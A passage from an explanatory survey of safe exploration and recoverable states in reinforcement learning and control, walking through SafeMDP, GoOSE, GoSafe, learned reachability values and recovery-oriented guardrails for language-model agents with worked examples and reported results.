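| 4 | 0.59 | certified | 2.10 | certified |
| 5 | −0.79 | may be unsafe | 1.40 | certified |
| 6 | −1.97 | may be unsafe | 0.15 | more than one move away |

Square 6 passes the safety test in the second round, but the rover cannot reach it in one move from square 3 or 4. Square 6 joins in the third round, when square 5 counts as a starting point. Square 2 is almost certainly firm ground, but it stays out because its only other exit leads to square 1, which may be unsafe.

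### Returning to the certified set instead of the start

To certify square 5, the computer only has to confirm that the rover can return to square 4 in one move. It does not plan a route to square 3, where the rover started. A square passes the return test if the rover can get from it to any certified square. Because the certified set grows with every round, the test stays short however far the rover has travelled.

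However, this gives the rover no more freedom than a rule about returning home. SafeMDP requires the agent to be able to travel between any two states in its initial set. The paper proves that every later certified set then has the same property, as long as the agent may pass through any state that meets the safety test. A rover that can get back to the certified set can therefore also get back to square 3, by a longer route.

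The wider target would give the agent more freedom if the initial set contained regions with no routes between them. In the ten-state example, an agent that started with H, B and C certified could also certify 1, 2 and 3. If it then moved from 1 to 2, it could no longer visit all the states it had certified, so the paper's guarantee of complete exploration would not hold.

### What SafeMDP guarantees

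The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, has certified everything that any cautious agent could certify knowing the feature only to within ε. Here δ is the permitted chance of failure, not the required chance of recovery.

The theorem needs extremely wide intervals. It sets

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta),$$

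where $B$ bounds how rough the feature can be and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements can give about it. With $\delta=.01$ and $\gamma_1=1$, the first interval already extends at least 171 standard deviations to each side. No rover would ever leave its starting square on those terms. The experiments instead fix β at 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations. By the model's own reckoning, a state that only just passes then has about an 8% chance of being unsafe. The paper says openly that this setting aims at safety in each round and not over the whole trip, so risk can build up as it did for the rover on thin ice.

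The test took place on a simulated piece of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, with a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, far more than the 5 degrees in Moldovan and Abbeel's simulation, but the safety threshold limited it to 25. Within 525 measurements, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater.

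Each part of the algorithm mattered. Without the return test, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path onwards. Without the safety test, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. When it measured the most uncertain certified place instead of an expander, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area. These results come from one site, and the kernel's settings needed tuning to keep the rover safe while still letting it explore a reasonable amount.

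### Exploring only towards a goal

SafeMDP tries to learn the whole boundary of the safe area, which wastes measurements if the agent only needs to cross it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) therefore adds a goal to the exploration. Its algorithm, GoOSE, works alongside any planner that ignores safety and checks each place the planner suggests.

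GoOSE keeps two sets of states. The pessimistic set contains the states that are safe even if the feature is as low as the intervals allow, so these states are certified as safe. The optimistic set contains the states that could be safe if the feature is as high as the intervals allow. If the planner suggests a state in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there. If the suggested state is outside the optimistic set, GoOSE rejects it and requests another. Otherwise, the agent measures certified states that could help determine whether the suggested state is safe, starting with those that might open the best route to the goal.

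GoOSE also repeats the three tests until no new states pass, instead of applying them once per measurement. On the line of squares, it would certify square 6 in the second round. In a chain of $m$ states where each certifies the next, SafeMDP needs $m-1$ rounds and GoOSE needs one.

Turchetta and colleagues compared the algorithms on 64 journeys across maps of 16 places on Mars. To find its first safe path, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP and about 13% as much travel. Another method, SEO, travelled much less than either, but it took about five times as long as SafeMDP to compute each step and might miss a path that exists. GoOSE may still have to measure everything SafeMDP would if the only safe route runs around the far side of the map, and its worst-case guarantee is the same as SafeMDP's.

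### Cars and other continuous systems

In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) plan smooth paths, because a car cannot jump from square to square and a fine grid of positions, speeds and headings would be enormous. Each path starts in a known safe region, passes through a place worth measuring and returns to the safe region within a fixed time $T$. The lower bound on the constraint must be nonnegative along the whole path. Any place where the interval for the constraint is at least ε wide is worth measuring.

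This rule leads to a limit on the number of measurements. If $w_i$ is the width of the interval at the place of measurement $i$, just before the agent takes it, then

$$n\,\varepsilon^2\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i^2\;\le\;C\,\beta_n\gamma_n,$$

where $C$ depends only on the noise. The left side grows in proportion to $n$. For the usual kernels the right side grows more slowly, so the inequality must eventually fail, and the agent runs out of places worth measuring before then. SafeMDP's limit has the same form but with the right side multiplied by the number of safely reachable states, which could be as many as 8,400 on the Martian site with its one-metre squares. The limit for continuous systems does not depend on any grid.

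The proof needs several assumptions besides an exact model of how the vehicle moves:

- The constraint is as smooth as the kernel implies, with a known bound, and $\beta_n\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$.
- The agent starts in a controlled invariant set inside the certified set. It can travel between any two points of this set within a fixed time, without leaving the certified set.
- The area from which it can go out and return has no parts that hang together by a single point or a thin line.
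- It can steer right up to the edge of the certified set and still come back, except where its own range stops it first.

The last assumption excludes systems whose motion cannot be reversed. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can turn only anticlockwise and has an obstacle somewhere on its circle. The pendulum must approach the obstacle to learn where it is, but by the time it detects the obstacle, it can no longer turn back. The guarantee of full exploration therefore does not cover one-way moves, although an agent can still explore safely up to the point where they begin.

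After each measurement, their faster algorithm, SageMPC, plans a new path from the current position instead of driving back, and keeps the return leg only as a backup. They compared it with the version that drives back, using 40 simulated runs of a simple wheeled robot whose safe region was its starting state. Both explored everything they safely could without violating the constraint, but SageMPC finished sooner. A version that also used a known limit on how fast the constraint could change finished sooner still.

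For a simulated car, they let the safe region grow. It consisted of every state in the certified set where the car could stand still, except those in a small margin at the edges. To return, the car only had to slow down and stop inside the certified set, so a plan of 25 steps was long enough, compared with 80 for the robot that had to return to its start. This is close to the most permissive form of the weaker recovery rule, in which every safe stopping place counts as a region.

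The car crossed a cluttered area without hitting anything. In another area, it had to explore almost everything to get around a large obstacle. This took 146 measurements, and the slowest planning step took about a quarter of a second. In a third area, the goal was unsafe, and the car settled at the best place it could reach without exploring the rest. These tests favoured the method because Prajapat and colleagues generated the obstacles from a Gaussian process, which guaranteed that the method's central assumption was true.

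### Random moves and unknown objects

Because wheels can skid, an agent that plans only for its intended moves can leave the certified set even if it knows where the danger is. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to moves with random outcomes whose probabilities the agent knows.

The return test is the hardest to adapt, because one attempt to get back may fail. Let $I$ be the states that pass the safety test, $S$ the certified set and $T(x,a)$ the random state that follows action $a$ in state $x$. The new operator keeps

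$$r(S,I)=S\cup\{x\in I:\ P(T(x,a)\in S)>0\ \text{and}\ P(T(x,a)\in I)=1\ \text{for some action } a\}.$$

The agent needs some chance of getting back and no chance of leaving $I$. The procedure repeats this check to find longer ways back, as SafeMDP does. It then replaces $I$ with the result and starts again, because any state the agent might end up in must also have a way back. This combines the growing and shrinking algorithms, and the agent gets back with probability 1 from every remaining state.

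Suppose an attempt to climb back succeeds one time in ten and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The state passes, since the robot can keep trying and has a probability above .99 of succeeding within 50 attempts. A route that works nine times out of ten does not pass if a failure might drop the robot onto unknown ground. Likewise, a move to a new state passes only if there is a way back from every place where the move might end.

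Shinde and colleagues compared their method with GoOSE, which they modified to check each intended state and replan if necessary. In the grid test, the robot landed on the intended square 35% of the time and slid diagonally otherwise. Another test used continuous positions. In the last test, a simulated arm had to push past containers that looked identical but whose weights ranged from 0.25 to 5 kilograms, without tipping any by more than about 18 degrees.

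| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 runs | GoOSE | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous positions, 425 runs per method | GoOSE | 42% | 50% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70% | 7% |
| | the same, with intervals that shrink when it is stuck | 88% | 10% |
| Containers, 55 runs | GoOSE, adapted | 36% | 51% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, less randomness assumed | 82% | 4% |
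| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, more randomness assumed | 76% | 0% |

Only the grid version includes the return test. Shinde and colleagues dropped it for continuous positions because sets of continuous positions are hard to store. Without it, the robot can get stuck. With the standard settings, about 23% of the continuous runs neither reached the goal nor broke the limit.

For the containers, the method learns a separate Gaussian process for each one, based on where the arm is relative to it, so earlier readings stay useful after the container has moved. The arm may go only where all the containers are safe, and this region can shrink as they move, which can remove the way back. Shinde and colleagues also tried the method on a real arm holding a spatula. The arm had to get past Pringles cans weighted with rocks, and it reached the other side in both arrangements of the cans without tipping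 any too far. An arm that went straight for the goal knocked them over.

### Safe regions that are not connected

All of these algorithms grow outward from the initial set. According to *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), SafeOpt was the first of this type and allows no failures during the search. SafeOpt tunes settings, such as controller gains, instead of moving through states. It can try any setting at any time, so it needs the safety test but not the other two.

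Suppose a controller has one gain, $a$, and its safety margin $g(a)$ is nonnegative for gains from 1 to 4 and from 6 to 9. Between 4 and 6, the machine vibrates until it breaks. The margin changes by at most 1 per unit of gain. SafeOpt starts at 2.5, where the margin can be at most 1.5 because it falls to zero at 4. Even with a perfect measurement there, SafeOpt can certify only the gains within 1.5 of the starting point, which is the interval from 1 to 4.

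More measurements do not help. To certify a gain of 6 from a gain $a$ in the lower interval, SafeOpt would need a margin of at least $6-a$, but the margin at $a$ is at most $4-a$, which is always at least 2 too small. If the best gain is 7, SafeOpt will never try it. Using the Gaussian process directly helps little, because its confidence intervals widen with distance from the measurements.

### How GoSafe crosses the gap

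SafeOpt treats each trial as a single success or failure, but a machine with a bad controller does not usually fail immediately. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) monitors the state as an unproven policy runs and switches to a backup policy while recovery is still possible.

GoSafe first runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state. When this yields no further gains, it runs certified policies from other starting states to learn which states each policy is safe from. This produces a certified set of pairs, each made up of a policy and a state from which that policy avoids failure. GoSafe tries policies from anywhere in the range only after this step, and always starts from a certified state. If the state reaches the edge of the certified states, GoSafe switches to a policy that it has certified for that state.

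Suppose the machine is a pole that has to stay upright, and GoSafe has learned that a gain of 2.5 can recover it from any lean of up to 20 degrees. GoSafe tries a gain of 5. The lean reaches 20 degrees, so the backup takes over and GoSafe records the trial as interrupted. It then tries a gain of 7, and the pole never leans by more than 12 degrees. GoSafe certifies this gain and runs SafeOpt from it, so SafeOpt can now explore the upper interval. An interrupted policy may still be good, so GoSafe may try it again if the backup's range later grows to 25 degrees.

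The backup policy can differ for each state at the edge, so GoSafe learns its own list of backup controllers. The methods based on control barrier functions need an engineer to supply such a list.

The theory guarantees that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the machine never violates a constraint, and that GoSafe comes within ε of the best policy it can certify. GoSafe can certify the best safe policy overall only if that policy keeps the machine away from the edge of the largest set of states that GoSafe could certify. If the best gain made the pole lean by 30 degrees before settling, and no backup could recover it from beyond 20 degrees, GoSafe would interrupt every trial of that gain. The proof also assumes that the system always behaves the same way from the same state, and that the computer can monitor the state continuously.

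In practice, each trial lasts a limited time and cannot show that a policy is safe forever, so it would be wise to keep the monitor running after GoSafe has certified the policy.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. GoSafe tuned two gains and measured the state 50 times a second. It used 20 trials for ordinary SafeOpt and 100 to learn where the backups worked. In the wider search that followed, it had to interrupt most trials, but it eventually found a second safe area that SafeOpt could not have reached. The pole never fell. Despite the many trials, the best controller in the new area was only slightly better than the old one.

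A standard method that tolerates failures found a similarly good controller after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but it dropped the pole 10 times in the first run and 7 times in the second. If the only consequence of a failure is having to pick up the pole, the standard method is the better choice.

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) lists a later algorithm, GoSafeOpt, among work on safe exploration. GoSafeOpt is meant to make this kind of search practical for larger systems. Exploring starting states is a bottleneck, since it took most of the planned trials even for one pendulum.

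GoSafe can reach safe policies that are separated from the known ones by unsafe policies, but it can't reach a safe place by crossing unsafe ground. It relies on danger building up gradually, through states from which a backup still works. A lake with thin ice in the middle may have safe car parks on both shores, but a backup wouldn't protect a rover crossing between them, because ice gives way all at once. To add the far shore to its list of safe regions, the rover would need evidence it can get without crossing, such as a measurement of the ice's thickness from the air.

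### When the starting assumptions are wrong

All of these guarantees assume a known initial safe set. A rover parked on firm ground can use its parking spot, but a new machine may have no known safe setting to start from. In *BOATS*, Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues (2024) used SafeOpt to tune controllers that suppress damaging pressure waves in gas turbine combustors. They found their first safe settings by testing several points beforehand, without the algorithm's protection. They also reused what they learned at one operating condition at the next, which reduced the number of trials.

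The kernel is a less visible assumption and probably a more dangerous one. In the earlier example, the rover was on square 3 with a reading of 2. Its model used a *length scale* of 3 metres, which sets the distance over which correlations fade, and this gave square 4 about one chance in 560 of being unsafe. If the true length scale is 1.5 metres, the expected value at square 4 is 1.60 with a standard deviation of 1.20, and the chance is about one in 11. The lower bound would then be −0.79, so the rover should not have gone there, but it could not have detected the error from its single reading.

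If the agent estimates the length scale as it explores, its early data come from a small area and provide little information about the ground further away. Dharmaputra and colleagues note that updating the length scale this way can give poor results, so SafeOpt normally keeps the kernel's settings fixed from the beginning, which means someone has to choose good settings beforehand.

For each Martian site, Turchetta and colleagues fitted the kernel to 1,000 noisy height measurements from random points on the map, which on a real mission could come from satellite images. This works when an agent can get rough data about the whole area without entering it. Another option is to deliberately choose a short length scale. The agent then takes smaller steps and may not explore much, but it is less likely to certify unsafe ground as safe. Shinde and colleagues repeated their continuous tests with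 three length scales. Their method outperformed GoOSE with all three, although they attribute most of its remaining violations to poorly chosen settings.

Because bounds may only tighten, a wrongly certified state stays certified and then helps to certify its neighbours. But the same rule can also reveal a problem, because if a new interval at some state does not overlap the old one, either the measurements were very unlucky or the assumptions are wrong. A designer could then have the agent stop exploring and return to its initial set, which never depended on the kernel.

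## Learning from data which states are recoverable

Cautious exploration requires a model that predicts how the machine moves and how quickly conditions change from place to place. There may be no such model for a robot walking over rubble or a program that shops online, but there may be records of earlier runs. A computer can use these records to estimate which states are recoverable, or at least which ones lie in the viability kernel. This method can handle far more variables than a grid can, but its estimates can be wrong. The most dangerous error is to label a *doomed* state, one from which failure is unavoidable, as recoverable.

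### Learning the worst future margin

Most of these methods learn a version of the value function $V$ from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. If $c(x)$ is the margin to failure in state $x$, then $V(x)$ is the smallest margin along the best possible future path. That smallest margin occurs either now or later, so

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{c(x),\;\max_u V(f(x,u))\Big\}.$$

Each recorded step contains a state, an action, the next state and the margin. The computer can use these data to correct its estimate of $V$ without needing a formula for $f$. A neural network usually stores the estimates, because it can generalise from recorded states to similar ones.

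Like its continuous counterpart, this equation has false solutions on which learning can settle. A discount factor γ slightly below 1 removes them:

$$V_\gamma(x)=(1-\gamma)\,c(x)+\gamma\min\Big\{c(x),\;\max_u V_\gamma(f(x,u))\Big\}.$$

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) interprets γ as the probability that the run continues for another step. With probability $1-\gamma$, the run ends immediately and only the current margin counts. This ensures that each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the equation has a single solution.

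However, that solution can put the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose a sledge slides towards a cliff at one metre per step and cannot brake. Its margin is its distance from the edge, or −1 once it has gone over. The true value is −1 everywhere on the slope, because the sledge always goes over the edge.

| Distance from the edge (m) | True value | Value with γ = .9 | Value with γ = .99 |
|---|---|---|---|
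| 1 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.98 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.52 | −0.95 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.17 | −0.91 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.86 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.72 | −0.80 |

Nothing can save the sledge, but it looks safe at distances of 4 metres or more with γ = .9, and 14 metres or more with γ = .99. Raising the required value from 0 to 1 would help little, since with γ = .9 the sledge would still look safe at 6 metres or more.

The exact discounted value is never too low, because it averages the worst margin over runs of random length, and cutting a run short can only hide a failure. Discounting can therefore make doomed states look safe, but not the reverse. Programs usually raise γ towards 1 during training, which moves the wrongly accepted states further from the failure boundary.

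Another option is to discount the margin itself. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) offers a discount that multiplies each future margin by γ for every step until it occurs, although the method doesn't need one because its time horizon is limited. A negative margin stays negative under this discount, so the boundary is correct in principle. But with γ = 0.9, a margin of −1 that lies 50 steps ahead shrinks to about −0.005, and a tiny error in the network could turn it positive.

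### Looking more than one step ahead

Learning one step at a time also spreads information slowly. If a robot falls at step 100, the fall first affects the estimate for step 99, then the one for step 98, and so on. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer stretch of the record for each correction. The program picks a random number of steps, up to 200, and takes the worst margin over that stretch, sometimes also including its current estimate for the state at the end.

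They tested this on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, whose walking controller stayed fixed. They trained the value function to predict whether the robot would fall or be hit by a ball. For comparison, they also trained a network directly on the worst margin later in each run, which requires complete runs. The table gives the share of states leading to failure that each method labelled safe.

| Test | One step, discounted | Longer stretches | Complete runs |
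|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, three tasks | 49–60% | 0.2–6.5% | 0.1–2.7% |
| Real robot, two tasks | 45–72% | 20–31% | 20–23% |

A version that looked only one step ahead but used no discount did about as badly in simulation as the discounted one. The slow spread of information therefore seems to have hurt performance more than the discount did, and longer training might have narrowed the gap. All the networks learned in simulation, and even the one trained on complete runs missed at least a fifth of the dangerous states on the real robot.

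### Nested sets from recorded runs

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoids discounting by applying the shrinking algorithm to a fixed set of records. The method starts with every state that has not failed. At each layer, a recorded step counts as a success if it caused no violation and ended in a state that survived the previous layer. A network estimates how often steps from each state succeed, and the method removes states where that rate is too low. Because each step is labeled only as a success or a failure, a violation 50 steps away produces as clear a signal as one just ahead.

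A state is viable if even one action works, so an average over recorded actions can mislead. Suppose the records contain 1,000 visits to state M in the ten-state example, and the agent moved on to state 4 in 950 of them and back to state L in 50. M is viable because the agent can always choose L, but only 5% of the recorded actions from M succeed. Wang and Zhang's usual threshold is 10%, so M would fail the test. L would then fail too, since its only move leads to M.

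To limit such losses, the method also keeps any recorded state from which a run survived for as many steps as the current layer requires. It would still remove M and L at later layers unless the records included long runs back and forth between them. The method never restores a state it wrongly removed, but if it misses a doomed state at one layer, it may remove that state at the next.

Wang and Zhang prove that the method never keeps a doomed state if each action has a certain outcome and the network never overestimates the share of successful actions by the threshold or more. With a threshold of 10%, an estimate of 12% for a state where no action succeeds would break this condition. The condition has to hold at every state and layer, which nobody can check from a finite set of records.

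They tested the method on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around a circular obstacle. To get the correct answers for comparison, they used a very fine grid. They also compared the method with FVI, which uses a known model of the car, and FISOR, which learns from the same 200,000 recorded steps with discounted updates.

| Method | Doomed states labelled safe | Safe states labelled doomed | Training time (s) |
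|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone Viability Learning | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 |

The new method had the best overall accuracy, but FISOR made none of the dangerous mistakes. Discounting alone would push errors toward the dangerous kind, so another part of FISOR probably prevents them, such as how it estimates the best action from recorded ones.

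Wang and Zhang then used the learned sets to check actions in 17 simulated robot and driving tasks. One network proposed actions by imitating the best low-cost runs, and another scored each proposal. If an action scored below .99, the program replaced it with the one of ten similar actions that had the lowest predicted cost. The replacement did not have to pass the check, so this method offers much less protection than a backup controller with a known route to safety.

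The method met the cost limit in every task, but the limit allowed an average of 10 cost units per run, so a method could meet it and still commit some violations. The method averaged about 0.4 units in the robot tasks and 0.3 in the driving tasks. A competing method, LSPC, earned more reward in the driving tasks (0.71 against 0.58 on the benchmark's scale), but its average cost was just over the limit.

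### Staying where a learned model is reliable

A computer can also learn a model of the machine from the records and practise in it, but the model may be wrong about states the machine has rarely visited. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* trains several models on the same data and treats states where their predictions differ widely as unsafe. Its safety filter steers the machine away from these states as well as from failure. As the machine collects new data under this filter, the models improve and the filter lets it enter more states.

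During training, the filter earns 1 point per step and loses $1/(1-\gamma)$ points when the simulated machine fails or enters an uncertain area. If failure comes after exactly $T$ steps, the discounted score is

$$Q=\frac{1-2\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = .99, the highest possible score is 100. A score of 90 corresponds to about 298 steps before failure, and a score of 0 to about 69. When the time of failure is random, solving the formula for $T$ gives a lower limit on the average number of steps before failure. Some failures can still come early even when that average is long. The score is also an estimate from a network.

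The paper tests the method on a cart balancing a pole and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. The method reduced training failures at least a hundredfold compared with the other methods, and the cart failed at most once in each of ten training runs. On the walker, its reward was similar to that of an established safe-learning method but lower than that of a method without safety measures. It also stopped improving, apparently because the reliable area grew too slowly. The method also needs some initial data, which is itself risky to collect.

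### Combining safety with the task

A safety filter that knows nothing about the task may keep overruling a controller that knows nothing about safety. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train one controller for both purposes by capping its task value at its safety value. When γ is close to 1, the controller in effect chooses the action with the largest

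$$\min\{\text{task value},\;K\times\text{safety value}\},$$

where $K$ sets the scale of the safety margin. Suppose a robot has three routes.

| Route | Task value | Safety value | Minimum with K = 1 | Minimum with K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50 | −2 | −2 | −20 |
| Middle | 30 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Slow | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The robot avoids the unsafe fast route in both settings. With $K=1$, it takes the slow route because the cap penalises the middle route, even though the middle route is safe. With $K=10$, it takes the middle route, which is the best safe option.

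The proof that the controller finds the best safe behaviour requires a large $K$. If rewards are at most 1 per step, γ is 0.99 and safe policies can come within 0.1 of failure, $K$ must be at least 1,010. Such a large $K$ can make training unstable, so Rao and colleagues tune $K$ by trial and error. They acknowledge that the strict guarantee no longer holds when neural networks replace exact tables.

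They tested the method in 11 simulated tasks, with an adversary trying to make the robot fail. The average cost over 1,500 test runs was zero in seven tasks and at most 0.03 in the others. If each failure adds 1 to the cost and ends the run, an average of 0.03 means about 45 failed runs. On a hopping robot, a separate safety filter had no failures but earned about a third as much reward.

### Keeping several safe actions available

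In the ten-state example, the viability kernel includes both C and M, although a single wrong move can doom the agent in M but not in C. Most learned values don't reflect this difference either. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that a common technique called *entropy regularisation* accounts for it. The technique gives the agent extra reward for choosing at random, in proportion to a setting called the temperature.

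A policy that has to stay safe can act randomly only in states with more than one safe action. With $n$ safe actions, its entropy is at most $\ln n$. Suppose the agent has two buttons in every state. In C, both leave it where it is, so it can choose between them uniformly at random and collect $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) of entropy per step. It can do the same in L, where both lead to M. In M, one button leads to L and the other to 4, so a safe agent must always press the first and collects no entropy.

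With γ = .9, the total is 6.9 for staying in C and 3.6 for starting the loop at L. If one button in state 3 leads to C and the other to L, with no other reward and a temperature of 1, the best policy picks C about 95% of the time. A large enough reward for being in the loop would make the best policy pick L more often.

Massiani and colleagues show that penalties for failure can approximate the safety requirement as closely as the designer likes. No finite penalty removes the risk completely, because a random policy gives every action some probability. But above a certain penalty, the most likely action in each state is the same as under the strict requirement, so a designer can train a random policy and then run only its most likely actions. In the researchers' tests, such policies generally withstood random disturbances to their actions better when the temperature was higher.

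### Learning to arrive

None of these methods learns whether the agent can reach a listed safe region. The Dyna-style method and the methods of Wang and Zhang, Rao and colleagues, and Massiani and colleagues teach the agent to survive, and the method in the humanoid study predicts survival under one controller. An agent that follows these methods may stay in places like the loop between L and M.

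To learn arrival, the computer also needs the function $g$, which is nonnegative exactly in the safe regions. With the signs used here, the 2021 reach-avoid paper's discounted equation is

$$W_\gamma(x)=(1-\gamma)\min\{c(x),g(x)\}+\gamma\min\Big\{c(x),\;\max\big\{g(x),\,\max_u W_\gamma(f(x,u))\big\}\Big\}.$$

Here, discounting makes the method more cautious. Suppose a car drives towards an empty car park at one metre per step, with nothing in its way. Let $g$ be 1 inside the car park and minus the distance to it outside. With γ = .9, the value is 0.80 at 1 metre, 0.52 at 2, 0.17 at 3 and −0.25 at 4. These are the values from the sledge example with the signs reversed. The method labels the state at 4 metres unrecoverable, even though the car can reach the car park from there.

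Discounting has the effect of cutting a run short, which can hide a later failure or prevent an arrival. Exact discounted values therefore overstate survival and understate recoverability, which is a good reason to train for arrival when people can list the safe regions. Setting $g$ to the largest of the separate $g_i$ would let one network learn to reach any of the listed regions. The network's own errors can still make it overstate or understate recoverability.

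In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train a network to steer the machine quickly into a small certified region, where a simple controller holds it. While the machine is running, the method simulates the learned controller from a given state and accepts that state as recoverable only if the simulated path reaches the region without failing. A badly trained network therefore reduces the number of states accepted as recoverable, rather than causing unrecoverable ones to be accepted. They report no safety violations on a lane-keeping task and a simulated drone with ten state variables. But the simulation requires an accurate model of the machine, so the method cannot be used when only data are available.

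### What demonstrations show

People can also show a machine which states are recoverable by operating it themselves. If a driver takes a car down a snowy lane and parks in the village, every state on the way was recoverable for that driver, in that car and in that weather. The drive is direct evidence of this, and nobody has to write a formula for the danger.

A safe demonstration provides much less information about what is unsafe than about what is safe. A driver may have avoided a field because the ground is soft, or because the field was out of the way. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) infers danger from better routes that the demonstrator did not take. Suppose a driver takes a 12-minute road although a track across three fields would take 7 minutes. If the driver wanted to save time and had no other objection to the track, at least one of the fields must be unsafe.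 If the driver crosses the outer two fields on other trips, the middle one must be unsafe. But a driver who did not know about the track would take the same road, and the inference would be wrong.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, inferring a constraint from expert demonstrations identifies all the states from which failure is unavoidable, including those where failure has already happened. An expert avoids all of these states, so safe demonstrations cannot show which of them are already failures.

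The learned constraint depends on the demonstrator's machine. The car in the earlier braking example needs 25 metres to stop, so an expert driving it at the same speed never gets closer than that to a wall. A lorry that brakes half as hard needs 50 metres. If its designers reuse the car's constraint, it will classify distances between 25 and 50 metres as safe, even though the lorry can't stop in time from there. If the car's driver is cautious and always keeps 40 metres away, the learned constraint may forbid distances between 25 and 40 metres that are safe for the car.

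Imitating the demonstrator does not avoid these difficulties. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) defines a safe state as one from which the car can reach a target set, and warns that the car may lose this ability whenever it departs from the expert's path. In Wang and Zhang's robot tasks, a network that only imitated the best recorded runs had an average cost close to the limit, while the complete method's average was 4% of the limit. The recorded runs came from a benchmark rather than from human drivers, but the copying errors are of the same kind.

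Demonstrations are more useful if they include recoveries. *SEVI* (2026) trains a robot's recovery policy on demonstrated corrective actions and keeps the policy's actions close to them. The robot uses this policy whenever its predicted risk or uncertainty is too high. Letting the robot discover recoveries by itself would be dangerous because it would have to experiment close to failure.

### Agents built on language models

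A *guardrail* is a program that checks a language model's output before anyone sees it or a computer acts on it. Most guardrails only block bad output. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that blocking isn't always safe when the model acts as an agent. If a model is steering a car towards an obstacle, blocking its next command leaves the car on course for a crash. In the terms used for other machines, refusal is a backup controller that does nothing, so it works only if the agent is already in a state where doing nothing is safe.

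Pandya and colleagues define failure by what happens in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget, rather than by the words the model produces. The agent cannot observe the world directly, so they define the safe set over its internal representation, which summarises its recent observations and actions. A representation is in the safe set if some policy based on it can avoid failure forever.

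But different situations can produce the same text. If a web page leaves out delivery charges, a basket listed at \$48 might cost \$48 or \$55. The paper's main definition assigns one state of the world to each representation. Pandya and colleagues also mention a stricter version, which would count this basket as safe under a \$50 budget only if every situation that fits the text were safe.

Pandya and colleagues' guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model with one billion parameters. They train it with the discounted safety equation to estimate the worst future margin after each possible action. These estimates serve as both the monitor and the recovery policy. If the estimate for the agent's proposed action is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard uses the estimates to choose a safer one. The monitor therefore learns to intervene while this recovery policy can still work.

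In the main test, a simulated car had to get past obstacles. At each step, the model was given a description of the scene and chose left, right or straight on. The table shows how several recovery policies performed when each controlled the car for the whole route.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with direct access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
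| Policy trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard was trained specifically for this task, while GPT-5 and GPT-4o had only instructions. Much stronger general models have appeared since, so the gap may be smaller now.

Pandya and colleagues also let ReGuard step in only when its monitor detected danger. They compared it with LlamaGuard, a guardrail that blocks output, which they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate collision. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused to act. It did not increase the number of runs that reached the goal. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three driving models they tested.

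Adding a good recovery policy to LlamaGuard hardly helped, because LlamaGuard raised the alarm too late. If a monitor checks only whether a car will crash in the next tenth of a second, a car heading for a wall at 20 metres per second is 2 metres away when the alarm comes, far too close to stop.

In the shopping test, the agent could remove at most five items from a basket before an automatic checkout, and the total had to end up under \$50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight baskets, and the small model ReGuard is based on succeeded with five. With so few baskets, ReGuard's result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%.

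In the third test, the guardrail acted as a passenger advising the driver, who was played by another language model. When ReGuard gave advice only at dangerous moments, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver that responded only to urgent advice, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and ReGuard adapted by pointing out the danger and writing its advice in capitals. But the researchers supplied the correct manoeuvre each time, so the test measured how well ReGuard could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out what was safe.

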